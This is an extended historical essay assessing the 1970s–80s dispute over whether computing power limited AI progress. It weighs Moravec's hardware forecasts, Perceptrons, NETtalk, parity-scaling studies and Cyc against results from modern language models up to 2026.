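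Whether the mainstream's beliefs were reasonable is also a separate question from whether it directed its effort well. A geologist may reasonably think that a site probably has no oil and still be right to pay for a test well, if the well is cheap and the possible oilfield is large. Similarly, AI researchers could have been right to doubt the raw power argument and wrong to do so little to test it. Experiments that nobody ran don't count as evidence against their doubts, because the results weren't available.

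### Thirty years at the trend

Moravec's own figures gave the mainstream a good reason to be patient. He estimated that the brain was a million times as powerful as a 1976 laboratory computer, and that the computing power available at a given price grew tenfold every five years. A million is six factors of ten, so a computer at the same price would match the brain after 30 years, in 2006.

Moravec's 1976 forecast of ten years relied on an unusually fast fall in prices and on linking many cheap processors. Two years later he was more cautious. He calculated that 10,000 supercomputers, costing a total of $100 billion, would equal a human brain, and that 20 more years at the usual trend would reduce the price to $10 million. He also acknowledged that people disagreed about how long it would take to write the right programs.

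Other published trends lead to similar dates. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he predicted that the doubling would slow to about every two years. Moravec listed the prices of small computers, which fell from $100,000 in 1962 to $10,000 in 1968 and $1,000 in 1974. The table assumes that each trend continued from 1976 and that computing power per dollar improved at the same rate. The second assumption is only roughly true for Moore's component counts.

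| Trend | Years for a millionfold gain | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year (Moore, 1965) | 20 | 1996 |
| Tenfold every five years (Moravec) | 30 | 2006 |
| Tenfold every six years (small computer prices) | 36 | 2012 |
| Doubling every two years (Moore, 1975) | 40 | 2016 |

On Moravec's trend, an error of a factor of 100 in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by only ten years.

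AI researchers could do little to bring these dates forward. Sales of consumer electronics paid for much of the progress, as they had when the price of a simple calculator fell from $1,000 in 1966 to $5 in 1976. AI laboratories bought a tiny share of the world's chips and would get the improvements whatever they worked on. Human effort was scarce, so it made sense to use it on problems that industry would not solve for them.

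### How long a project should wait

Steady improvement can even make it faster to postpone a large computation. Suppose a job would take *T* years on today's computer. If the researchers wait *w* years and buy a new one at the same price, the total time until they finish is

*w* + *T* × 10^(−*w*/5) years.

This total is smallest when the job, once started, takes 5 / ln 10, or about 2.2 years. It is therefore faster to delay a job that would take longer than that today, and to start a shorter one at once. On the assumptions used earlier for McCarthy's proposal, developing a vision program with 100 tests of 20 pictures each would have taken ten years on a KA10. A researcher who waited three years and four months before starting would have finished in about five and a half years, including the wait.

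This is a strong defence against the charge that AI should have built a brain-sized computer in 1976, but it does not justify neglecting smaller experiments. The trials Moravec gave up would have taken days or weeks, well below the limit of 2.2 years. The calculation also assumes the researchers already know which program to run. If they need a series of experiments to find out, postponing the whole series delays what they learn from the early ones.

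### Chess as the nearest example of steady gains

The mainstream's other main defence was that no known method improved steadily towards general intelligence as computers became faster. Chess programs did improve this way, but only at chess. In August 1978 a program from Northwestern University won one serious game and drew another against the international master David Levy, who still won the match. Moravec attributed much of the program's success to its computer, which executed 14 million instructions per second, about ten times as fast as earlier machines used for chess.

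Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories made a cleaner comparison in the early 1980s. To measure the benefit of computation alone, he had versions of his chess program Belle play one another with the same knowledge but different search depths. Each extra level of search added roughly 200 rating points, about the difference between one class of tournament player and the next.

It was reasonable to doubt that this would carry over to language or common sense. Chess has exact rules, a small board and an unambiguous result, so a program can generate every legal move and recognise a win. Nobody could write equivalent rules for conversation. But the experiment showed that researchers could measure how much performance improved with computing power, and very few did so outside chess.

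### What anyone could have looked up

The growth of computing power was public knowledge. Eight of the 11 publications on hardware that Moravec listed in 1976 were *Scientific American* articles. He also calculated that computers were far from their physical limits. At room temperature, a KA10 processor used about 10¹⁸ times the theoretical minimum energy for the information it processed, while the brain used about 10⁸ times the minimum.

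Estimates of the brain's storage capacity were also old. In 1950 Alan Turing reported estimates ranging from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he guessed that a machine would need no more than 10⁹ bits to imitate a person well in a typed conversation. A PDP-10's full main memory held just under 10⁷ bits, about a hundredth of Turing's figure. His figure was only an informed guess, but it came from a founder of the field and suggested that computers like the PDP-10 might be much too small.

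Some mainstream plans were also long enough for the trend to matter. Lenat and Feigenbaum, for example, planned Cyc over 20 years, during which computing power per dollar would rise ten-thousandfold on Moravec's trend. They dismissed faster hardware as a constant factor, but a factor of 10,000 could change which methods were practical before the plan was complete.

### What *Perceptrons* showed about size

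The most influential evidence on learning came from *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969). A *perceptron* is a simple learning device that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s. It has many small detectors that each examine some of the points in a picture. The device multiplies each detector's answer by an adjustable number, called a *weight*, and adds the results. It answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by changing the weights whenever it gives a wrong answer.

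Minsky and Papert asked which tasks such a device could learn and how the cost grew with the size of the picture. One of their proofs concerns whether a figure is *connected*, meaning all in one piece. Suppose each detector sees only a small area, and take a long figure whose two ends can each have one of two shapes:

1. The original figure is in two pieces, so its total must be below the threshold. Say the threshold is 0 and the total is −1.
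2. A change to the left end joins the pieces. The total must now exceed 0, so the change must add more than 1. Say it adds 2.
3. A change to the right end alone also joins the pieces. Say it adds 2 as well.
4. Both changes together leave the figure in two pieces again. But no detector can see both ends, so the changes add 2 each and the total is 3. The perceptron wrongly answers that the figure is connected.

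More small detectors or a faster computer would not help, because the argument holds for any weights. Detectors that cover more of the picture can solve the problem, but on a grid of 100 by 100 points some would have to cover many hundreds of points each, and the number of possible detectors of that size is astronomical.

Learning time was another difficulty. A well-known theorem guaranteed that a perceptron would eventually find suitable weights if they existed, but Minsky and Papert pointed out that trying every possible setting would also find them eventually. They showed that for some geometric tasks, learning time grows faster than exponentially with the number of points.

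They also reported that perhaps as many as a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and similar machines, which usually did well on very simple problems and much worse on harder ones. Making the system larger or running it longer seldom helped much. In the 1970s this was the most direct evidence anyone had about learning and scale, and it supported the mainstream view.

Its scope was narrow, however. The theorems covered devices with one layer of adjustable weights, and the experiments used the small computers of the 1960s. Minsky and Papert themselves thought that simple weight adjustment was practical when the detectors suited the task, as in Samuel's checkers program. They also wrote that computer scientists knew very little about "how much computation a job should require", which was a reason to distrust confident opinions on either side.

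### Backpropagation

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, a way to train networks with more than one layer of weights. Between the input and the output, such a network has *hidden units*, each of which computes a weighted sum of the signals it receives and passes on a value between 0 and 1. Training repeats four steps:

1. Present an example and compute the output.
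2. Compare the output with the correct answer.
3. Work backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error.
4. Change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

The hidden units can therefore learn to detect useful combinations of inputs, which people previously had to choose or leave to chance. One standard test was XOR (*exclusive or*), in which the network must answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. A network with hidden units can do this, but a perceptron that sees the inputs separately cannot, for the same reason that it fails on the connected figures.

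Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, was unimpressed that a neural network had needed 2,232 presentations to learn a rule with only four cases. That year he and Minsky reissued *Perceptrons* with a new final chapter. In Papert's summary, they suggested that the new theories might rest "on quicksand" because they relied on toy problems, with no analysis to show that the networks would still work at a realistic size. He compared networks with brute force search programs, which also "scale very badly".

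### What NETtalk gained from size and training

The best-known larger network was NETtalk, which learned to convert English spelling into speech sounds. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) describe it in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*. The network saw the text through a moving window of seven letters and had to produce the right sound for the middle letter, using the other six as context. The standard version had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 adjustable weights, including thresholds.

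A network with 10,000 weights processed about two letters per second on a VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of roughly 1 MIPS. Scaling from that speed, the larger standard network would take just under three days to make 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's speech, with an average of five letters per word. It learned to choose 95% of the sounds correctly. It had no rules of English pronunciation, although people had chosen how to represent the letters and sounds and had supplied the correct sound for every letter.

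Sejnowski and Rosenberg also varied the network and the amount of training:

| Change | Test words | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no hidden units to 120 | 1,000 common words | 18% | 2% |
| From a 7-letter to an 11-letter window | 1,000 common words | 5% | 2.5% |
| From no training on the dictionary to five passes | 20,012-word dictionary | 23% | 10% |

The wider window halved the errors with only about 50% more weights. On the child's speech, the error rate followed a *power law*, so each doubling of the training reduced the errors by the same factor. These were steady gains from larger networks and more computation, on a task with many irregularities. The seven-letter window was partly a result of slow computers. Sejnowski and Rosenberg wrote that their computing resources limited them to small networks, which is direct evidence for the bottleneck claim.

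The gains were still a weak basis for predictions about intelligence. The largest networks had only a few times as many weights as the smallest, and adding the first hidden units changes what a network can represent as well as its size. The dictionary results after training include words the network was trained on. The percentages also measure accuracy on single sounds, and if errors are independent, 90% accuracy per letter gives only a 48% chance of getting a seven-letter word right. Meanwhile DECtalk, which used a stored word list and hand-written rules, already converted text to speech well enough to sell.

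A second example came from games. In *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski described networks that reached an intermediate-to-advanced level after training on positions scored by a human expert. They had published early results in 1987. The expert's scores were a form of knowledge, but nobody had to turn them into rules.

### Parity and the opposite result

Tesauro and Janssens (1988), in *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, measured how learning changes as a problem grows. They used *parity*, the task of deciding whether an odd number of inputs are on. XOR is parity with two inputs. Parity is an extreme case because knowing all but one of the inputs gives no information about the answer.

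| Inputs | Average presentations needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95 |
| 4 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 20,000 |
| 8 | 500,000 |

Training time grew roughly as 4ⁿ for *n* inputs. Each training example also took longer to process, because the number of weights grew roughly as the square of *n*. A computer a million times faster could therefore handle only about nine more inputs in the same time. Tesauro and Janssens concluded that backpropagation, and probably every known method for training networks from labelled examples, was suitable only for problems in which small groups of inputs carry useful information.

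NETtalk shows how much a network's learning time depends on the task. If pronunciation were as hard as parity, a network with NETtalk's 203 inputs would have needed around 10¹²² presentations to learn it. NETtalk learned in days, because a few neighbouring letters are usually enough to determine a sound. Papert had recommended asking which tasks networks suit instead of whether they are good in general, and on this evidence he was right. But that approach also undermines his blanket warning about scaling, since scaling also depends on the task.

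The parity study also shows that poor settings can make a method look worse than it is. With two inputs, Tesauro and Janssens's network needed an average of 95 presentations, compared with the 2,232 that Papert cited. The figures are not strictly comparable, because their network had more hidden units and their average gave extra weight to fast runs. But they had also tuned the settings, using 10,000 training runs to test each combination on the smaller problems. The whole study took several weeks of processor time on a workstation.

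By 1988, researchers knew that the evidence on scale was mixed. In *Scaling and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Ahmad and Tesauro listed among the open questions how many examples and training cycles a problem of a given size requires. In *Scaling Relationships in Back-Propagation Learning*, Tesauro had found that learning time followed a power law as the training set grew, but only for small sets. These results justified larger experiments but were not enough to predict their outcome.

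### Could the networks have run in 1970?

Papert rejected the explanation that networks had revived because computers were now fast enough. He wrote that the influential demonstrations used small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". Comparing machine speeds lets us check this for NETtalk. A KA10 ran at 0.38 MIPS, so the three-day run would have taken about a week with no other users. With a load of 10, it would have taken more than two months, and ten such runs would have taken about two years.

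Papert was therefore right that one run was possible, and his claim was even fairer for XOR. It supports the mainstream's diagnosis, because the field in 1970 lacked an idea, namely an effective and widely known training method. But "with ease" overlooks the many runs needed to choose a network's size and settings. The claim is also awkward for the critics of networks, because if the computers had been adequate since 1970, researchers could have discovered much earlier what such networks could do, and few had looked.

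### An experiment that would have separated the positions

By 1987 a laboratory could have tested the rival views on NETtalk's task by holding back 2,000 of the dictionary's 20,012 words as a test set and using the rest in two ways.

One team would train networks with computing budgets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 MIPS-hours, choosing the best size of network for each budget. (A MIPS-hour is an hour of work on a 1 MIPS computer.) Another would write pronunciation rules by hand, with budgets of one, three and ten person-months. Both would use the same words and face the same test, and the first team would repeat its runs with fewer training words, to separate the effect of computation from the effect of data. The three views lead to different expectations:

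| View | Networks given more computing | Rules given more expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power is the main limit | Errors keep falling | Errors level off |
| Knowledge is the main limit | Errors soon level off | Errors keep falling |
| Basic ideas are missing | Errors level off well above human performance | Errors level off well above human performance |

The largest run would take about 14 months on a 1 MIPS workstation but four days on one of the biggest scientific computers. The 1,000 MIPS-hour run needed less processor time than Lenat had already given Eurisko. Critics could reasonably object that pronunciation suits networks, so the laboratory should repeat the test on a problem that knowledge engineers had already tackled. Mass spectra, which DENDRAL interpreted, would have been a good choice because chemists had published large collections of them.

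A cruder version was possible in 1976, before backpropagation was widely known. The program would store every letter of the training words with its neighbours and its sound. For each new letter, it would find the most similar stored case and copy the sound. With 18,000 stored words of seven letters each, every new letter would need about 126,000 comparisons. At 20 instructions per comparison, a KL10 would take between five and six hours to test 2,000 words. Sejnowski and Rosenberg put the whole dictionary at nearly 2 million bits, which would have fitted in a PDP-10's memory. A typist entering one word per minute could have copied it in about eight weeks. Researchers could have varied the number of stored words to see whether more memory and computation kept improving the results.

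Neither version could have established whether enough computing power would produce general intelligence. A trend that holds over four factors of ten on one task may stop at the fifth, or may not hold on another task. But the results would have replaced some opinions about scale with measurements, and the work would have taken a few people a year.

### Verdicts on the three claims

The mainstream was justified in rejecting the claim that raw power was sufficient. Nobody had a method that achieved human-level vision even slowly, as McCarthy's test required, and both *Perceptrons* and the parity study gave examples in which more of the same would not help. An advocate of raw power could object that a method which succeeds only on a large scale would have looked like a failure on every computer of the period. But so would a method that never succeeds, so the objection was a reason to run larger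 experiments and gave no grounds for confidence in the result. *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* stated that there was "no guarantee" existing ideas would be enough, which fitted the evidence well.

The evidence justified suspending judgement on the necessity claim. McCarthy went further and held that existing computers were adequate. His best support was that good ideas sometimes save enormous amounts of computation. DENDRAL's specialised rules, for example, had reduced it by a factor of up to 30,000. But those rules replaced a very wasteful general method in one narrow subject, and it was far from obvious that the brain is equally wasteful. Moravec noted that the parts of nervous systems that biologists had mapped, including much of a sea slug's brain and the circuit that controls a locust's flight, were efficiently wired. Natural selection also acts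 against unnecessary nerve tissue, which uses energy. This does not prove that a computer needs as much power as a brain, but anyone who claimed that a millionfold saving was possible had to demonstrate it, and nobody had.

The bottleneck claim was reasonable for some branches of AI but not for others. Builders of expert systems had good evidence that knowledge limited their programs, and researchers in theorem proving had good evidence that faster machines would add little. Extending that conclusion to vision, speech and learning was not reasonable, because researchers in those fields reported that slow computers restricted their experiments. A defender of the mainstream could reply that every scientist would like faster equipment, and that such complaints do not show what would have happened with it. This objection is serious, since few groups had compared the same program at different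 levels of computation, but it applies equally to the confident denial that hardware mattered, which was also made without such comparisons.

### The case for a small share of effort

The allocation of research is harder to defend than most of the beliefs. Even someone who thought Moravec was probably wrong had reason to pay for a test of his claim. Two per cent of DARPA's billion-dollar Strategic Computing Initiative was $20 million. That would have paid for a large scientific computer at $10 million and 40 person-years of work at the $250,000 per person-year that Lenat and Feigenbaum budgeted for Cyc.

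If the results had a one-in-ten chance of making the programme's remaining spending 25% more productive, the expected gain would be about 2.5% of the budget, slightly more than the cost. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the investment could have been worthwhile even if no one thought the raw power argument was likely to be right.

The neglect was also only partial. IBM worked on statistical speech recognition, chess programmers used the fastest computers they could get, and DARPA paid for parallel machines and a vehicle that steered by vision. Much of the work needed to guard against underestimating computing power was therefore already under way, outside the AI mainstream or at its edges. The main omission was that few researchers measured how a program's performance changed with computing power while its knowledge stayed the same. Such measurements would have required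 few resources, but nobody had made them a regular part of the field.

Computing power had a stronger claim to 2% of the budget than other unpopular ideas because everyone expected it to grow enormously, on a schedule that engineers had published. A laboratory could not fund every such idea at that level, since 50 of them would use up the whole budget, and the 1970s and 1980s produced plenty, including new logics, new theories of memory and new kinds of computer. It could not know which new logic would matter in 20 years, but it could be fairly sure that its successors would have computers thousands of times more powerful, so it had good reason to find out which of its methods would benefit.

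## What results since 1988 show about each side's claims

From about 1990, the computers available to AI researchers became thousands and then millions of times faster. The results since then are evidence about which side was right, which is a separate question from which side was reasonable in 1988. None of them isolates the effect of faster computers, because methods and data changed at the same time.

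### Cyc after forty years

Lenat began Cyc in 1984 and worked on it until his death in 2023. The table compares the forecast he and Feigenbaum made in 1987 with the outcome.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Under a million frames | About 30 million assertions |
| Labour | 200 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | About $200 million |
| Learning mainly by reading | After about ten years | Not achieved after 40 |

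An assertion is a single fact or rule, while a frame describes a whole concept. Cyc's progress reports from around 1990 and 1995 imply 10 to 20 assertions per concept. If that ratio held, 30 million assertions cover 1.5 to 3 million concepts, more than the plan required. Cyc therefore received as much hand-entered knowledge as its founders thought necessary, and it still did not learn by itself.

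A defender could still answer that Cyc was too small. Around 1990 Lenat's team estimated that Cyc's first million assertions covered 0.1% of common sense, and that it would need between 10% and 50% before it could learn for itself. That implies between 100 and 500 million assertions. But in 1991 Lenat put the threshold at about 10 million facts, to be reached by 1994 or 1995. Cyc passed 10 million but fell far short of 100 million, so its history is clearer evidence against Lenat's forecast than against the idea that enough knowledge would let it learn for itself.

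Entering knowledge also remained slow. Lenat's team estimated that each rule took about 80 minutes in total, including debugging. At that rate, 2,000 person-years would yield only 3 million rules, so most of the assertions must have come from quicker methods.

Lenat and Feigenbaum supposed that a program with enough knowledge would need no sophisticated control structure. In practice the Cyc team found a general inference engine too slow and added specialised ones, about 20 at first and eventually more than 1,100. Faster hardware did not solve the problem, even though, on Moravec's trend, a computer at a given price became 100 million times as powerful over Cyc's 40 years. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that speed was not the remedy for hand-written logic.

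The company that took over the project stayed in business, but its known products relied on standard methods from expert systems, data integration and information retrieval. Cyc never took part in public benchmarks, so outsiders could not measure what its common-sense knowledge added.

### Lighthill's forecast and a proof from 2026

Lighthill doubted that general learning systems with large knowledge bases would arrive in the twentieth century, and they did not. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, and theorem proving was his clearest example.

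In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, Lighthill's own speciality. The problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commentator gw infers that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same initial training. Both are *large language models*, neural networks that learn by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a vast collection of text. After this stage, called *pretraining*, developers train the network further, partly by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful answers.

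The arithmetic behind Lighthill's warning still holds. A model that chooses among 100,000 tokens at each step could write 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens, and a computer a billion times faster would extend an unguided search by less than two tokens. The model succeeds because training gives it an extremely strong heuristic for which continuations are worth writing. Lighthill did not foresee that a computer could learn such a heuristic. The training takes an enormous amount of computation, so faster machines helped theorem proving mainly by producing better heuristics to guide the search.

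### Robots, speech and chess on faster computers

According to Moravec, the computing power available to robotics began to rise above 1 MIPS around 1990 and reached 100 MIPS, in expensive workstations, by the mid-1990s. Robots then began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances at high speed. In 1998 he added that machines were reading text, recognising speech and translating languages.

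The timing fits the bottleneck claim, and rough calculations for two older programs show how much faster computers alone could explain. HARPY needed 28 million instructions per second of speech, so a 100 MIPS workstation could have run the 1976 program more than three times faster than real time. The Stanford Cart's program took about 10 minutes per metre at 1 MIPS, so at 100 MIPS it would have taken about six seconds per metre, or 600 metres an hour. Driving at 90 kilometres an hour would have required a computer 150 times faster still, so robots that reached such speeds must also have had better methods or an easier task.

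Chess was the clearest success for speed. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess was a fixed target of the kind for which Lenat and Feigenbaum had made an exception. Deep Blue's success did not extend to other tasks, and Albanie (2025) remarks in *Reflections on 2025* that the machine could not recognise a photograph of a chess piece.

Moravec's own figures count against the sufficiency claim. He notes that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. This was ten times his 1976 estimate for the brain, and the machine cost less than a large scientific computer of the 1970s, yet nobody had a program that would have given it human-level intelligence. Moravec could reply that he had since raised his estimate to 100 trillion, but he would then be conceding that the 1976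 figure was too low. He could also reply that robotics researchers had no access to supercomputers, in which case the claim has not been tested.

### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

The best-known modern argument for computing power is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that throughout the history of AI, general methods that exploit growing computation, chiefly search and learning, had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same year, in *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. In image recognition, for example, people had designed the networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

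Sutton's argument is more limited than the sufficiency claim, because researchers still have to discover methods that keep improving as computation grows. Researchers in the 1970s had few such methods. Chess search improved with more computation, but perceptrons seldom did.

Albanie calls his version of the argument the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it to Moravec's 1976 essay. His evidence includes his own experience as a vision researcher at Oxford, where he spent months designing specialised networks until, in early 2021, a simple system pretrained with far more computation outperformed them. This is one person's testimony, and it comes from vision, where Moravec's case was strongest from the start.

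A blog post in reply, *The compute theory of everything* (2026), accepts that AI needs enough computing power but argues that this is not sufficient, because language models have a limited design. It cites AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a search of possible moves with a neural network that judges positions. AlphaZero supports the case for mixing methods, but it is also a good example of what Sutton recommended, because it learned by playing against itself rather than from human games.

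### Were the old computers fast enough?

Calculating how modern methods would perform on 1970s computers is one way to assess McCarthy's view that those machines were fast enough for human-level AI.

Two recent studies suit this comparison because they used small language models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained networks with 1.6 to 29 million weights and measured how well they predicted text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used larger training runs and tested their models on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. The times below assume, in the KL10's favor, that it needs only one instruction per arithmetic operation and has unlimited memory.

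| Training run | Operations | KL10 | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest that Gundlach and colleagues used to fit their curves | 10¹⁶ | 176 years | 1.5 hours |
| Largest by Patel and Han | 10¹⁹ | 176,000 years | 64 days |

Neither run produces anything near human-level intelligence.

Running a trained model takes much less computation than training it, about two operations per weight for each token. A KL10 could therefore produce a token every two seconds from a network with 1.6 million weights. But even at eight bits per weight, that network would not fit in a PDP-10's full main memory. With 100 billion weights, each token would take about 31 hours.

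No method in these studies comes close to supporting McCarthy, but his claim concerned programs that nobody had written, so the slowness of existing ones cannot refute it. How quickly researchers reduce the computation needed for a given result is better evidence. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computation needed to reach one level of accuracy in image recognition fell 44-fold in seven years. It also argues that this figure understates the value of ideas, because a task may need an astronomical amount of computation before anyone has a workable method. The ideas that first make the task possible therefore reduce computation far more than later refinements do. This supports the researchers who thought AI lacked basic ideas.

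According to an influential estimate, better algorithms reduced the computation that language models needed by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, the millionfold reduction that McCarthy needed would take only about 15 years. But Gundlach and colleagues found that most of this reduction is unavailable at small scale. They removed recent improvements from small networks, singly and together, and measured how much more computation the networks then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold reduction, and they estimated that the untested ones would add less than another factor of ten, for a total below 100.

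### Methods that need scale

Much of the remaining saving came from replacing *LSTMs* with *transformers*. An LSTM, the older type of network, processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier tokens. A transformer can use all the earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimated the factor at about 77 at the scale typical of 2017.

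Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the computing savings they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the move to transformers and a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text it is trained on. An earlier statistical analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had concluded that changes in how steeply performance improves with scale contributed very little. Gundlach and colleagues have stronger evidence because they trained both transformers and the older type of network themselves, though their largest figures are extrapolations from small models.

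This finding is some of the best modern support for the bottleneck claim. If a good method shows only a small advantage on a small computer, researchers with slow machines have little reason to adopt it, even if they think of it. Slow computers can therefore keep researchers from recognizing good ideas, as well as delay tests of them.

However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because their computing power was growing. If computing power had stayed limited, they might have found methods that make better use of small machines. AI had something like this limit during the plateau at 1 MIPS, and many researchers did look for such methods. They found excellent ones for narrow tasks, such as DENDRAL's specialised rules and HARPY's beam search, but no general method that came near human ability.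 This is only moderate evidence against McCarthy, because the field was tiny compared with today's industry.

Since then, the computation used to train notable AI models has grown much faster than Moravec's trend of tenfold every five years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.1-fold a year, or tenfold about every 20 months. Part of the difference is that developers of recent models have also spent more, whereas Moravec's trend was for the computing power available at a fixed price.

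Such growth can exaggerate algorithmic progress, because a method's measured advantage increases as people use it in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the distortion is small when companies compare their models every few months, which he guesses they do. The distortion could be enormous over the decades between a PDP-10 and a modern data centre.

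### The acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements that might seem to separate the effect of better methods from that of greater computing power. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) reported the *log-perplexity* of the company's models on text held back from training. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each correct token, so a lower figure means better prediction.

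In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

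Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in computing makes the loss fall more and more slowly. Unless the acceleration is a measurement error, it must have another cause, such as better methods or a sudden increase in computing. The commentator gw favours both causes, suggesting that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is.

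The data cannot settle this because they show when each model appeared but not how much computation went into it. Raschka (2026) wrote in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that he would still like to see the same chart plotted against training computation, a measurement few AI researchers made in the 1970s and 1980s.

Log-perplexity also leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. This kind of improvement depends on an idea about how to train a model, but the training itself takes a great deal of computing power.

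### Two readings of large language models

Both sides of the old dispute can find support in large language models. On one reading, the models vindicate those who emphasized computing power. Pachocki writes that the various methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Developers used a general learning method and enlarged the networks and training runs, without having to interview experts and write down their rules as the builders of MYCIN had done.

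On the other reading, Feigenbaum was right that performance depends on knowledge, and only the hand-coding failed. Raschka writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. Prediction requires the kind of facts that Minsky's frames were meant to hold. For instance, a model can better continue a sentence about tickling somebody if it knows about feathers. Language models are also much less brittle than expert systems, as Lenat and Feigenbaum expected of any program with broad common knowledge. Their mistake, on this reading, was to think that people had to enter a lot of knowledge by hand before a machine could learn efficiently from text.

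In a partial test, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with equal amounts of computation. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The choice of text therefore mattered more than the design of the model, which favours the knowledge reading.

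But Patel and Han think work on models still mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of computing usable by preventing failures that occur when networks and training runs grow. They also expect careful selection of text to matter less for large networks, which have room for a lot of poor material. The experiment was too small to test either point.

Another weakness of the knowledge reading is that Lenat and Feigenbaum defined knowledge so broadly that almost any successful program would confirm their principle. They made a more definite prediction in their plan for Cyc, and that prediction failed. The computing-power reading does not support Moravec's statement that brute force solutions to most AI problems were already known in 1976. Language models needed an effective way to train networks with many layers, and the best also needed transformers and reinforcement learning.

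Language models also needed text. The 2019 collection in Patel and Han's experiment held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. At four bytes per token, that would fill a PDP-10's main memory about 30,000 times. So much text was available in digital form because cheap computers had brought a large part of the world's population online. Faster hardware had therefore contributed to the knowledge in language models even before anyone used it to train them.
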